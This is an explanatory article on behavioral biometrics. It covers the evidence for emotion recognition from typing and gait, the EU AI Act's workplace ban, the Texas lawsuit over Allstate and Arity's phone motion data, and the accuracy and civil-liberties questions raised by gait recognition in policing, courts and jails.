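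For *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics* (2011), Epp, Lippold and Mandryk recorded 12 people's typing during their normal computer use and regularly prompted them to rate their emotional state. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from the typing whether someone was in a given state. These were 77% to 88% accurate for six states, including nervousness, sadness and tiredness, and 84% accurate for anger. However, the training and test data came from the same 12 people, so the classifiers may have partly relied on recognizing the typing of people who were often nervous, rather than detecting nervousness itself.

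As with tests for rare diseases, most alarms would be false. If 10 of 200 office workers are angry, a program that correctly classifies 84% of the angry workers and 84% of the others would flag about 8 workers who are angry and 30 who aren't.

*An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach to Multimodal Stress Detection in a Simulated Office Environment* (Naegelin et al., 2023) describes a larger experiment that studied stress at work more directly. The researchers gave 90 people realistic office tasks and put some of them under pressure, for example by interrupting them with chat messages. Mouse and keyboard data predicted participants' self-reported stress better than heart data did. This is some of the better evidence that typing contains information about stress. But the researchers controlled the tasks, and at a real desk typing also changes when someone switches from email to a spreadsheet.

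Research on gait relies more on acted emotions and observers' judgments. In *Recognition of Affect Based on Gait Patterns*, Karg, Kühnlenz and Buss (2010) recorded people walking in a neutral, happy, sad or angry way on request. From a single stride, a program trained on the same person's walking recognized the emotion 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 70% for people who weren't in the training data, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Randhavane and colleagues (2019) reached 80% with the same four categories in *Identifying Emotions from Walking Using Affective and Deep Features*, but they used observers' judgments as the correct answers. Neither result shows how well a camera in an office corridor could detect real sadness that an employee is hiding.

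### Do expressions reveal emotions?

The best-known objection to emotion recognition concerns faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people do scowl when angry or smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face. They give three main reasons:

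- People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.
- The same face can accompany different states. Someone may scowl because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.
- Expressions vary between cultures and situations, so a pattern found in one group may not hold in another.

EU lawmakers took up this objection. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, criticizes emotion recognition for the same three problems: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite the review when discussing doubts about accuracy. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's agency for digital government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), goes further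 and states without qualification that AI can't reliably infer people's emotions from data. That is too sweeping if it means the data contain no information about emotion, but it is fair as a warning against using such inferences to judge individual employees.

Some researchers reply that expressions mean more in context. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used neural networks to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions tend to occur in certain situations, such as weddings or sports, and that these associations were 70% the same across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But the study can't show whether a program could tell what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them.

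Another reply is to combine several signals. In *Introducing WESAD*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) fitted 15 people with chest and wrist sensors that measured movement, heart activity, breathing and sweating. Their system distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy in people who weren't in the training data. However, the researchers caused the stress by having participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic, so the system may have partly recognized the breathing of someone who is talking.

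A program can also compare people with their own usual behavior, which is the most promising way to make emotion recognition more accurate. In the walking experiment, accuracy was much higher when the program already had data on the walker. But this approach is more intrusive, because an employer would have to keep a long record of each worker.

Barrett's review covers faces, so it doesn't directly show that typing or gait is a poor guide to emotion. But anger doesn't make everyone type or walk in the same way either, and researchers have tested these signals on far fewer people. A company selling such a product should have to show that it works on new people in ordinary working conditions by comparing its results with what those people say they feel.

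### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The ban applies if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does someone sell the AI system, put it into service for this purpose or use it? The ban binds both software companies and the employers or schools that are their customers.
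2. Does the system infer emotions or intentions from biometric data?
3. Does this happen at work or in education?
4. Is the purpose something other than medical care or safety?

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban as limited to emotions inferred from such data, for consistency with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Under this reading, the ban covers inferring emotions from how people type, stand or move, but not from the text they write. It covers typing rhythm even if the system couldn't identify the typist, because the Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the one in EU data protection law, doesn't require that the data can identify anyone.

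On this reading, Myndoor's plug-in falls outside the ban, although the Italian authority cited the ban against it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission's distinction is also hard to justify by the harm to workers, because a message complaining about a manager probably reveals more about someone's mood than the pauses between their keystrokes do.

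The Commission gives many examples of where the line falls:

| Practice at work or in education | Banned? |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from typing rhythm, posture or movement | Yes |
| Inferring emotions from written text | No |
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | No |
| Concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Yes |
| Detecting fatigue or pain | No |
| Tracking where students look during an online exam | No |
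| Estimating how interested or attentive students are | Yes |

Fatigue and pain are exempt because the Act treats them as physical states, but physical and emotional states are hard to separate. The typing experiment with 12 people counted tiredness as an emotional state, and stress has both physical and emotional signs. The Commission generally treats monitoring workers' stress as forbidden. It also warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", but a company might still try to sell a boredom detector as a fatigue detector.

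"Work" covers job applicants, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed, wherever they work. "Education" covers schools, universities and vocational training, online or in person, as well as admission tests. The ban doesn't apply outside these settings, but the Act still classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, which brings other duties.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and the Commission says that systems for detecting burnout or depression in employees don't qualify, although systems that help an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions do. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress or loss of concentration if either creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines, but may not use the data to assess performance. Myndoor described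 its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", but the exception doesn't cover general wellbeing.

The maximum fine for breaking the emotion ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for a newer ban in the same article of the AI Act, on AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented. *EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026) places the emotion ban in the same 7% tier.

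### Enforcement so far

Regulators seem to have done little with these powers. The Myndoor case ended in a warning under data protection law, not a penalty under the AI Act. In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. The inspections may not have concerned emotion recognition, even though call centers are an obvious place to look for it, because the agency also enforces the bans on manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted collection of face images.

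California has taken a similar approach. AB 1883 forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict someone's emotional state, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). Unlike the EU ban, it is meant to apply to software that measures whether employees are tired. Its description of surveillance tools also includes those that collect employees' communications, so it might cover a product like Myndoor's if the employer used it for surveillance. The measure has exemptions, including for industries subject to federal law or contracts.

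### A call-center dashboard, a fatigue alarm and a tutor

Scott describes an "agent wellbeing" dashboard that reads call-center workers' emotions from their voices and displays an emoji face beside each name. Such a dashboard is illegal in the EU, even if it is called a wellbeing tool. An employer may use the same technology for personal training, but only if the human resources department can't see the results and the results can't affect anyone's promotion or assessment.

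Software is allowed to detect anger in the customer's voice, for example to help the worker deal with a difficult call, but it would have to analyze only the customer's side of the conversation. The Commission doesn't discuss managers rating workers by how angry their customers sound. This seems to fall outside the ban because the system infers nothing about the worker's emotions, but the unreliable score would still put pressure on the worker. A company could also transcribe the worker's speech and analyze only the words, which the Commission's exclusion of text appears to allow.

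An alarm that warns a truck driver who is falling asleep is legal without the safety exception, because it detects fatigue rather than emotion. The rule against reusing data to judge performance applies only to systems that rely on the exception, so the emotion ban doesn't stop an employer from recording which drivers get tired most often, although data protection law may. If the employer updates the alarm's camera to detect anger as well, the anger detector needs the exception, and the employer must show that it is necessary to protect life or health.

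A tutoring program could infer frustration from a student's wrong answers, messages, typing rhythm or face. A school may use a program that relies on the answers and messages, but not one that relies on the typing or the face, even if the program only uses the result to offer an easier exercise. A student who chooses the same program at home may use all of its features. Similarly, the Commission says the ban applies to a language-learning app when a school requires people to use it, but not when they use it independently. A teacher who assigns such a program as homework could therefore bring it under the ban, unless the developer turns off emotion recognition for school accounts.

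## Phone motion data sold to insurers: Texas against Allstate and Arity

On January 13, 2025, Texas sued Allstate and its data company Arity, accusing them of secretly collecting location and movement data from the phones of more than 45 million Americans and using it to raise car insurance prices. The Record's *Texas sues Allstate, alleging it violated data privacy rights* reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state attorney general under a state's general privacy law. Allstate says it complies with all laws and that people "consent in a simple and transparent way". Neither this lawsuit nor a related class action has determined whether the allegations are true.

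### Tracking code inside ordinary apps

Arity makes a software development kit, a package of code that developers can add to their own apps. Texas alleges that Arity paid developers millions of dollars to include it, with bonuses for enlarging the dataset. The complaint names four apps. Life360 lets family members see where everyone is, GasBuddy and Fuel Rewards help people save on fuel, and Routely is Arity's own app.

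According to the complaint, the data passed through these steps:

1. The code recorded the phone's location, speed and direction, along with readings from its accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer (which works as a compass). It could do so every 15 seconds or less.
2. From these readings came a list of trips, with their start, end and distance, and of events such as speeding, hard braking or picking up the phone while traveling at certain speeds.
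3. The apps separately sent Arity their users' names, addresses and advertising IDs, so that it could match the trips to people.
4. A program called Drivesight gave each person a driving risk score. Another product, ArityIQ, let insurers look up someone's driving behavior when that person asked for a quote.

Gizmodo's *Texas Sues Allstate for Collecting Driver Data to Raise Premiums* describes the two products in the last step. Texas says Arity shared the data with Allstate and sold access to other insurers, but the state doesn't name them. The Record found announcements of partnerships with CSAA Insurance Group and with an insurance marketplace run by Google Cloud.

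The 45 million people may not all have had Arity's code on their phones, because the database also contains data from cars. The complaint says carmakers including Toyota, Mazda and Jeep sold driving data to the companies. Many of the 45 million were probably not Allstate customers. *Eppley et al v. The Allstate Corporation et al*, a complaint by drivers, says Allstate insures 16 million people, which would leave at least 29 million others.

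### What the apps told their users

When Texas sued, The Record compared the privacy policies of several apps that Texas had linked to Arity:

| App | What its privacy policy disclosed |
|---|---|
| MyRadar, a weather app | Shares data with Arity, but says this won't affect insurance prices |
| Life360 | May share location, motion sensor readings and driving events with unnamed partners; no mention of Arity or of selling data to insurers |
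| GasBuddy | Sells precise location to business partners; no mention of Arity or insurers |
| Fuel Rewards | May sell precise location in a way that identifies the user; no mention of selling it to Arity or Allstate |

A careful reader of the Life360 policy could therefore learn that the app shared motion data, but not that this might affect the price of their car insurance. *Arellano et al v. The Allstate Corporation et al*, another complaint by drivers, says that the app developers, too, may not have understood everything the code did in the background.

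According to the Texas complaint, Arity told consumers that the Routely app would help them understand their driving. But on its website, Arity told insurers that they could use the app to offer "personalized discounts or surcharges at renewal". Texas also calls some of Arity's privacy statements deceptive, including the claim that it does not "sell personal information for monetary value".

### The lawsuits in late 2026

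Texas had warned Arity in November 2024. State law gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, and Texas says Allstate and Arity did not do so. It wants them to delete the data, compensate consumers and pay up to $7,500 for each violation of the privacy law and $10,000 for each violation of the insurance code.

Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that a judge ruled in a one-page order on April 10, 2025, that Texas courts have no jurisdiction over the parent company, Allstate Corp., or over Arity 875, which developed the tracking technology. The order ended the claims against those two companies without deciding whether they had broken the law. *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025), which the Texas Attorney General's Office filed that December, still lists five other Allstate and Arity companies as defendants.

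Texas appealed the part about Arity 875. The appeals judges seemed split at a hearing on May 21, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026), although the chief justice suggested that Texas could sue the company. No ruling had been widely reported by early December.

The drivers' class action has made more progress. On March 3, 2026, Jeremy Daniel, a federal judge in Chicago, dismissed only three of their 38 claims. Reuters' *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* (2026) explains that the drivers can now try to prove the companies illegally intercepted their data and reported their driving inaccurately. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. Keller Rohrback's *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation*, a page from one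 of the drivers' law firms, says the companies answered the remaining claims in April. As of mid-November, the page listed no trial date.

The drivers have yet to show that anyone paid more because of the data. Allstate argued that they hadn't alleged that their rates went up. According to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, the judge agreed that the complaint doesn't compare premiums from before and after the alleged misuse. He also ruled that drivers can't recover an overcharge if a state regulator had approved the insurer's rates. They can still seek statutory damages, which don't depend on the size of the overcharge.

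### General Motors

Texas had filed a similar lawsuit against the carmaker General Motors (GM) in August 2024. It accused GM of collecting driving data on 1.8 million Texans and selling it to companies, two of which turned it into driving scores for insurers. GM's data came from the cars themselves, and GM allegedly pressured drivers to sign up for the features that collected it. Those drivers knew they were signing up for something, whereas people with Arity's code on their phones may never have heard of Arity.

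The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also took action against GM, announcing a settlement in January 2025 that bars the company from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Texas has so far obtained no result as firm against Allstate. Drivers are also suing GM and two data companies, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk. In *In re: Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), a federal court in Georgia dismissed some of the claims against the two data companies and let others proceed.

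### The driver and the passenger

A phone in a moving car mostly measures the car's motion. When the driver brakes, every phone in the car slows down at the same rate, so the driver's phone and a passenger's phone produce nearly the same record. Texas argues that the companies therefore blame people for how their taxi driver, bus driver or friend drives. The class action adds that the software could record a roller-coaster ride as driving.

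Phone use could make the error worse. A passenger can read messages during the trip, but software that treats the phone's owner as the driver would count this as distracted driving.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If someone drives $m_d$ miles and travels another $m_p$ miles as a passenger, the phone records hard braking at the rate

$$r=\frac{m_d r_d+m_p r_p}{m_d+m_p}$$

where $r_d$ is the person's own rate of hard braking per mile and $r_p$ is the rate of the people who drive them. Suppose Maria drives 100 miles a week and brakes hard once. She also rides 50 miles in taxis, whose drivers brake hard four times. Her phone records five events in 150 miles, or 3.3 per 100 miles, which is over three times her own rate. Recording her for longer doesn't help, because the taxi rides continue. The same error could make a reckless driver look safe if he spends most of his travel time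 on a gently driven bus.

Phones offer some clues about who is driving, such as whether the phone has connected to the car's Bluetooth. Allstate's chief executive told Fortune (2018) that the sensors were precise enough to show which hand a phone was in, though knowing that would not show who was driving. Gharib and colleagues could not tell the left hand from the right, which gives reason to doubt the claim, but they used only six-second recordings.

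A company could try to recognize drivers by how they move, but that would mean collecting a behavioral biometric to correct a driving score. Asking "Were you driving?" after each trip would be simpler and less intrusive, but it only works with people who know an app is scoring them.

US credit reporting law also covers companies that supply information about consumers to insurers, and it forbids materially misleading reports. National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026) reports that Judge Daniel applied this rule to the drivers' allegations. He held that giving insurers phone motion data as a record of someone's driving would be misleading without saying that the person may have been a passenger.

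### How consent can fail

According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Texas alleges that Allstate and Arity chose apps that already used location so that people wouldn't notice the extra collection. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the alleged choice of apps "a dirty trick". Phones ask for location permission for an app as a whole, not for each piece of code inside it. Someone who lets a family app show their location to their children therefore gives the same access to any tracking code in the app.

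An app's consent may also count in place of its user's, even if the user knows nothing about it. US wiretapping law generally allows a company to intercept a communication if one party to it agrees, and Judge Daniel accepted that the apps had agreed by including Arity's code. The drivers' wiretapping claims survived only because this exception doesn't apply to interception intended to commit a crime or another legal wrong, and the drivers allege that the purpose here was to break credit reporting law.

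Even a user who reads everything can't know what later models will infer. Someone who installed a fuel app in 2017 might have guessed that it could reveal speeding, but could hardly have foreseen that a few seconds of phone motion would help to estimate age, or that step counts would help to predict diabetes. The reported allegations against Arity concern driving, not health, and what else could be inferred depends on which data Arity kept. A car can stop from highway speed in about four seconds, so the code probably has to read the sensors several times during the stop to detect hard braking. If the phone then sends only the words "hard braking", the record contains little about how its owner walks, but if it sends the raw readings, future models could extract much more. Users can't learn which of these happens from a privacy policy that says only that the app shares "sensor data".

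Refusing location access can also mean losing the service. A family location app is useless without it, so users can't withhold the data from the tracking code alone unless the developer gives them a separate choice. Texas says Arity offered no way to opt out of the sale of data. Bank customers who object to typing checks face a similar problem.

Bystanders don't get to choose whether their behavior is recorded. A taxi passenger's phone records how the driver accelerates, brakes and takes corners. Even if the passenger fully understands and agrees to this, nobody has asked the driver. The driver's behavior is then recorded under the passenger's name, so the system could treat both of them unfairly.

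### Can lower prices make it fair?

Insurers say monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums. Allstate adds that people who share data through apps with Arity's code can also get emergency assistance and track their fuel use. It says they share the data after "a clear notice and explicit opt-in process". MyRadar's chief executive says his app always asks users to opt in.

This argument has some merit. Without driving data, insurers have to rely more on facts such as age and address. A careful 19-year-old can't change her age, but she can show that she drives slowly. Allstate advertises discounts through Drivewise, a program with its own tracking app. If a customer joins such a program knowing what it records and how that could affect the price, it's hard to see why a regulator should forbid it.

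But this argument only defends monitoring that insurers offer openly, not monitoring through hidden code. Fortune reported in 2018 that only about 10% of US drivers had insurance plans based on monitoring, and that privacy concerns kept many others away. If Texas is right, Arity may have collected data from people who had turned such plans down.

Even when an insurer openly offers a discount for monitoring, refusing can become expensive. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are safe drivers who cost it $700 a year each, and the other half are risky drivers who cost $1,300. Without monitoring, everyone pays $1,000. If nearly all the safe drivers accept monitoring to get the $700 price, the insurer has to charge everyone else almost $1,300. A safe driver who refuses monitoring to protect her privacy then pays nearly $300 more than before. A discount is therefore fairest when drivers can still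 afford to refuse it, and regulators could limit the price difference between monitored and unmonitored drivers.

### Recording employees to train AI agents

Employees have even less freedom to refuse than app users, because they depend on their employer for their income. This matters for AI agents that operate computers, because developers can train them on recordings of people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes as they do the same work. Employers are an obvious source of such recordings.

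Suppose an insurer wants to record its claims handlers to train an AI agent. It could let them decline the recording, or only its use for training, or only its use in judging their performance. A promise to keep the recordings out of performance reviews would help, but if everyone with a work computer must take part, staff can only protect themselves by keeping private matters off that computer. Leaving the program later would also have limited effect, since deleting someone's recordings doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Some employees may agree only because they fear losing their jobs, even though the agent might eventually replace them.

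The insurer could reduce the risk to the health privacy of the people it records by deleting the exact key timings and smoothing the cursor's path before storing anything. Programs like neuroQWERTY need exact timings to look for Parkinson's disease, but an agent that fills in forms mainly has to learn what to type and where to click, so these changes would do little harm to its training.

That would still leave the contents of the screen, which here include accident reports and messages from customers who never agreed to their use in training an AI model. The insurer could avoid this by paying volunteers to process invented claims. The resulting agent might be worse at handling messy real claims, so the insurer would have to accept weaker performance or ask the customers for consent too.

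## Gait recognition in policing, prisons and intelligence

Police use gait analysis when a camera has filmed a suspect but not the suspect's face. In October 2026, police in the Indian city of Nagpur arrested a man on suspicion of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. They say they identified him by his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, although they also used AI tools and other technical data (The Hitavada, *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker*, 2026). It is hard to tell how well such methods work in practice because most claims about deployed systems come from the companies that sell them.

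### Watrix in China

The best-known seller is Watrix, a Chinese company. In 2018 its chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, told China Daily that its software could search an hour of video in ten minutes with 94% accuracy. Global Times reported a range of 50 meters. Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round* says a later version works in real time and has a claimed accuracy of up to 96%.

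Chinese police have used the software, but little is known about the results. Huang said that Watrix had signed deals with police in Shanghai and in Beijing's Fengtai district, and that security officials in Xinjiang were interested. In *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, he told the South China Morning Post about police trials in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing. China Daily reports that police tested the software for over 1,000 hours and that it was used in more than 20 cases. According to ITPro's *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners*, authorities used it to spot jaywalkers and, along with other methods, to track down suspects. These figures don't show how often the software identified the wrong person.

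The accuracy claims mean little without the number of people searched and the time between recordings. Huang also said the software works from any angle, at night and when people change their clothes. But *MPANet*, a research paper that Watrix co-wrote, lists overcoats, carried objects, viewing angles and crowds among the things that make gait recognition difficult in real scenes. The claims are probably true only under good conditions.

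### The BRIAR program

Much better evidence comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a program that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in November 2021. It aims to identify people from more than 300 meters away, or from drones and watchtowers, by combining face, body shape and gait. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of troops and infrastructure as intended uses. According to Xiaoming Liu's talk *Biometric Recognition*, seven full teams and two smaller ones started, and two full teams reached the last phase.

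Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the test data. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,760 volunteers filmed from up to 1,000 meters away. The volunteers posed and walked indoors, then walked around a marked square outdoors, sometimes carrying a backpack or pretending to use a phone. Cameras on the ground, on roofs and on drones filmed them, in one case during a snowy January in Chicago.

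One of the two remaining teams, led by Michigan State University, built a system called FarSight. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, explain how it works:

1. The system finds each person in the video and follows them from frame to frame, even when people cross paths.
2. It sharpens faces that distance and moving air have blurred.
3. Separate neural networks turn the face, body shape and gait into embeddings.
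4. The system compares each embedding with those of known people and combines the scores, giving more weight to whichever source has the clearest images.

The main test used long-range or elevated footage of 424 people. The system searched for them in sets of about 880 people, most of whom never appeared in that footage. The table shows how often the right person was among the 20 best matches, when that person was in the set. It also shows how often the system missed someone in the set when its threshold was strict enough that only 1% of searches for people outside the set returned a match.

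| What the system used | In the top 20, face visible | In the top 20, face unusable | Missed, face visible | Missed, face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 79.1% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 90.6% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| All three | 95.5% | 91.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Gait is good at producing a shortlist. It put the right person in the top 20 more often than the face did, even when the face was visible. An earlier version of FarSight had reached only 49.5%. But gait is poor at determining whether a person is in the set at all, which a watch list requires. Suppose 50,000 people a day walk through a station and ten of them are on a list of this size. With all three sources and visible faces, the system would correctly flag five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 other people.

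These results may still overstate how well gait recognition works. Volunteers in the later recordings seem to have done the indoor and outdoor parts in a single visit of up to four hours, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would recognize them months later, when accuracy usually falls. FarSight's gait network also receives ordinary video frames instead of silhouettes, so it may recognize people partly by their build or clothing. *GaitFace* (2026) tested other systems on people filmed in several sessions and found that those systems performed poorly with new viewpoints, changed clothes and carried objects.

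The 2025 NIST evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite as independent confirmation tested face recognition and gave the systems only one frontal photograph of each known person, so it doesn't confirm anything about gait. FarSight missed 32% of people, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems. In AFCEA's *BRIAR Program Tackles Thorny Biometrics Challenges*, Lars Ericson, then BRIAR's program manager, called body signatures such as gait "much less mature" than face recognition.

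### Gait as evidence in court

Courts heard from gait experts long before these systems existed. *Guarding the Gait*, a law article, describes a 2008 trial in which the prosecution proposed to call a podiatric surgeon who had testified in English criminal courts over twenty times. He had seen about 38,000 patients, but that experience doesn't show how often he would mistake one person for another on poor security footage.

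A more careful method is to state how strongly the evidence points to the suspect. Two analysts at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands compare 20 traits, such as the position of the knees and feet, and give the court a likelihood ratio:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{similarity}\mid\text{same person})}{P(\text{similarity}\mid\text{different people})}$$

The probability that the suspect is the person in the video depends on both this ratio and the other evidence. Suppose the ratio is 100. If the other evidence puts the probability at 50%, the gait evidence raises it to 99%. If the suspect is one of 10,000 people who could have been there, the gait evidence raises it to only about 1%. Gait evidence is therefore much weaker when police found the suspect by searching for a similar walk than when something else led them to the suspect. In a Dutch arson case, police arrested a man based on a gait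 analysis, but they then found more evidence and he confessed.

A court in an EU country accepted a gait report from the company Cursor Insight as evidence in a murder case, according to Biometric Update's *Gait, body structure biometrics accepted as court evidence in EU murder case* (2025). The footage was so poor that the company could use only 31 measurements, compared with more than 150 in a laboratory. The company says 30 of them pointed to the same suspect and one was neutral. Many such measurements are correlated (a tall person tends to have long legs and long strides), so they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. They also show only which suspect was the better match and don't rule out that the gunman was someone else. The court accepted the report before the trial began, which doesn't mean it found the report convincing.

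Indian police are relying on a similar comparison in a murder case from June 2026, in which a camera filmed a hooded person following the victim. Police wanted to check whether this person was the suspect, according to Parab (2026) in *Pune Police Rely On Gait Analysis To Link Co-Accused To Lohagad Fort*. Biometric Update's *Indian police turn to gait biometrics in high-profile murder investigation* reports that a defense lawyer replied that gait can show a resemblance between two people but can't prove they are the same person. Ivan Birch, a British forensic gait analyst, likewise said in 2022 that it is "not true in the forensic context" that gait analysis can identify a person, according to Biometric Update's *Gait analysis forensics following other biometrics into the courtroom*.

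### Wristbands and camera analytics in US jails

Jails already know who their inmates are, so they mostly monitor movement and vital signs for other reasons. Kimery (2026), in *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag*, reported in September that wearable sensors and AI camera analytics were spreading. Dorchester (2024), in *Wristwatched*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes three of the wearable systems:

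| System | What it records | Where jails have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Talitrix | Heart rate, location and contact between inmates | Fulton County, Georgia, which later canceled the contract |
| OverWatch, by 4Sight Labs | Vital signs and movement | Kittitas County, Washington, among others |
| OMNI | Heart rate and location, five times a second | Missouri |

The stated purpose is to save lives. Anderson's *World of Wearables*, an article for the American Jail Association, mentions medical crises, self-harm, assaults on officers and the cost of wrongful-death settlements. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *REJECT BRIEFCAM AI SURVEILLANCE IN COOK COUNTY JAIL* (2026) reports that the Chicago jail had its highest death rate on record in 2023, but opposes using the video analysis program BriefCam there.

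There is little evidence that the wristbands work. Dorchester writes that OMNI's maker had no data to release on whether its system saves lives, and that an alarm is useless if nobody is free to respond. Fulton County paid Talitrix $7.4 million while its jail had no full-time healthcare provider. A useful study would compare deaths and response times in similar jails with and without the devices, and count false alarms.

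Kimery reports that rules on consent, retention and secondary use are inconsistent. These gaps have practical consequences:

- **Consent:** The manufacturer leaves it to each jail whether inmates can opt out, according to 4Sight Labs' *Data Privacy*. In Florida, inmates who refuse a health wristband can lose privileges and time off their sentence.
- **Retention:** Without a time limit, a jail could keep the heart rate and movements of someone it held for one night and never charged.
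- **Reuse:** Dorchester warns that prosecutors could use location or health data against people still awaiting trial, or that staff could infer gang membership from who stands near whom. It is also unclear whether the companies follow US health privacy law.

A company's promise about reusing data protects people only as far as a rule backs it. In *This Surveillance System Tracks Inmates Down to Their Heart Rate*, a supplier's chief executive and a sheriff's office official describe the data as "view-only", but the article also says the system could eventually warn staff when two inmates who might fight come near each other. That use may be sensible, but it is new, and inmates would have no say in it.

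4Sight Labs says its devices can also track movement alone, with the biometric sensors turned off. This would protect inmates' heart data but not necessarily their gait data, since Koffman and colleagues showed that people can be recognized by their walk from wristband data. It is unclear whether OverWatch stores enough detail to identify inmates this way.

### Finding a patient or following a protester

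A hospital could use gait recognition to find patients with dementia who wander off. It would store a recent video of each patient walking, and when someone went missing, the software would look for the same walk on the hospital's cameras. Police could use the same software and model to follow a protester. They would only have to replace the patient's video with one of the protester.

Both uses are practical because the software works at a distance, without a visible face or the person's knowledge, and can use existing cameras. BRIAR's teams had to write software for any hardware instead of developing their own sensors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to develop long-range biometrics and facial recognition algorithms*. Cursor Insight advertises its gait software for existing security cameras and drones, both to find people in distress and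 to detect nervousness or "suspicious behavior", as G2's *Walking Recognition* shows. China's newer cameras can flag a suicidal person on a bridge or a crowd forming, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

Naming an unknown protester is much harder. Governments have passport photographs of most adults, but no comparable collection of gait recordings. FarSight's test set contained an average of about 90 photographs and 11 video clips per person, which police would rarely have. Even if they did, the recordings would become outdated, and a search among millions of people would return far too many wrong matches.

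Police could use gait to follow a masked protester from camera to camera until they can identify the person another way, such as when the person takes off the mask, gets into a car or unlocks a front door. This requires no gait template from before the protest, and the person usually wears the same clothes throughout. There are few candidates to compare, because someone who leaves one camera's view can only have reached a few others.

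Footage collected for safety could also supply the missing templates. A jail's cameras film people walking every day, and the jail has their names on record. If it keeps the video, police could later use it to build a gait database of former inmates, including people who were never convicted. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) has already put the BRIAR recordings to a further use, drawing on footage of 2,077 people to study how much embeddings made for identification reveal about sex and body mass index.

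Jager and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse data like the BRIAR dataset, and access to it requires government approval and an ethics review. These restrictions protect the volunteers, who agreed to take part and can withdraw, more than they protect everyone else, because Liu and colleagues have also trained a version of FarSight using only publicly available data.

AI agents could make these tools easier to use. Xiaoming Liu's talk presents FusionAgent, in which a multimodal language model receives a video and a request to identify the person in it. The model selects which face, body or gait recognition programs to run, compares their results and returns an identity. An investigator could use such an agent without knowing how the programs work or how often they are wrong.

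### Security and civil liberties

Police and security agencies have a reasonable case for using gait, because criminals cover their faces and cameras often record them from behind or from too far away to show a face clearly. A former Delhi police officer quoted by Biometric Update says gait analysis isn't conclusive but can strengthen a case that rests on other evidence. It could also help clear an innocent suspect whose walk is distinctly different from the one in the video.

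The civil-liberties objection is that people can't tell when a camera is analyzing their walk and can't easily change how they walk. Gait recognition could let an employer or government identify protesters who wear masks to stay anonymous. Inaccurate systems can also cause harm, since a wrong match can lead police to question or arrest someone. Consent means very little in jails, where inmates can't leave and may be punished for refusing.

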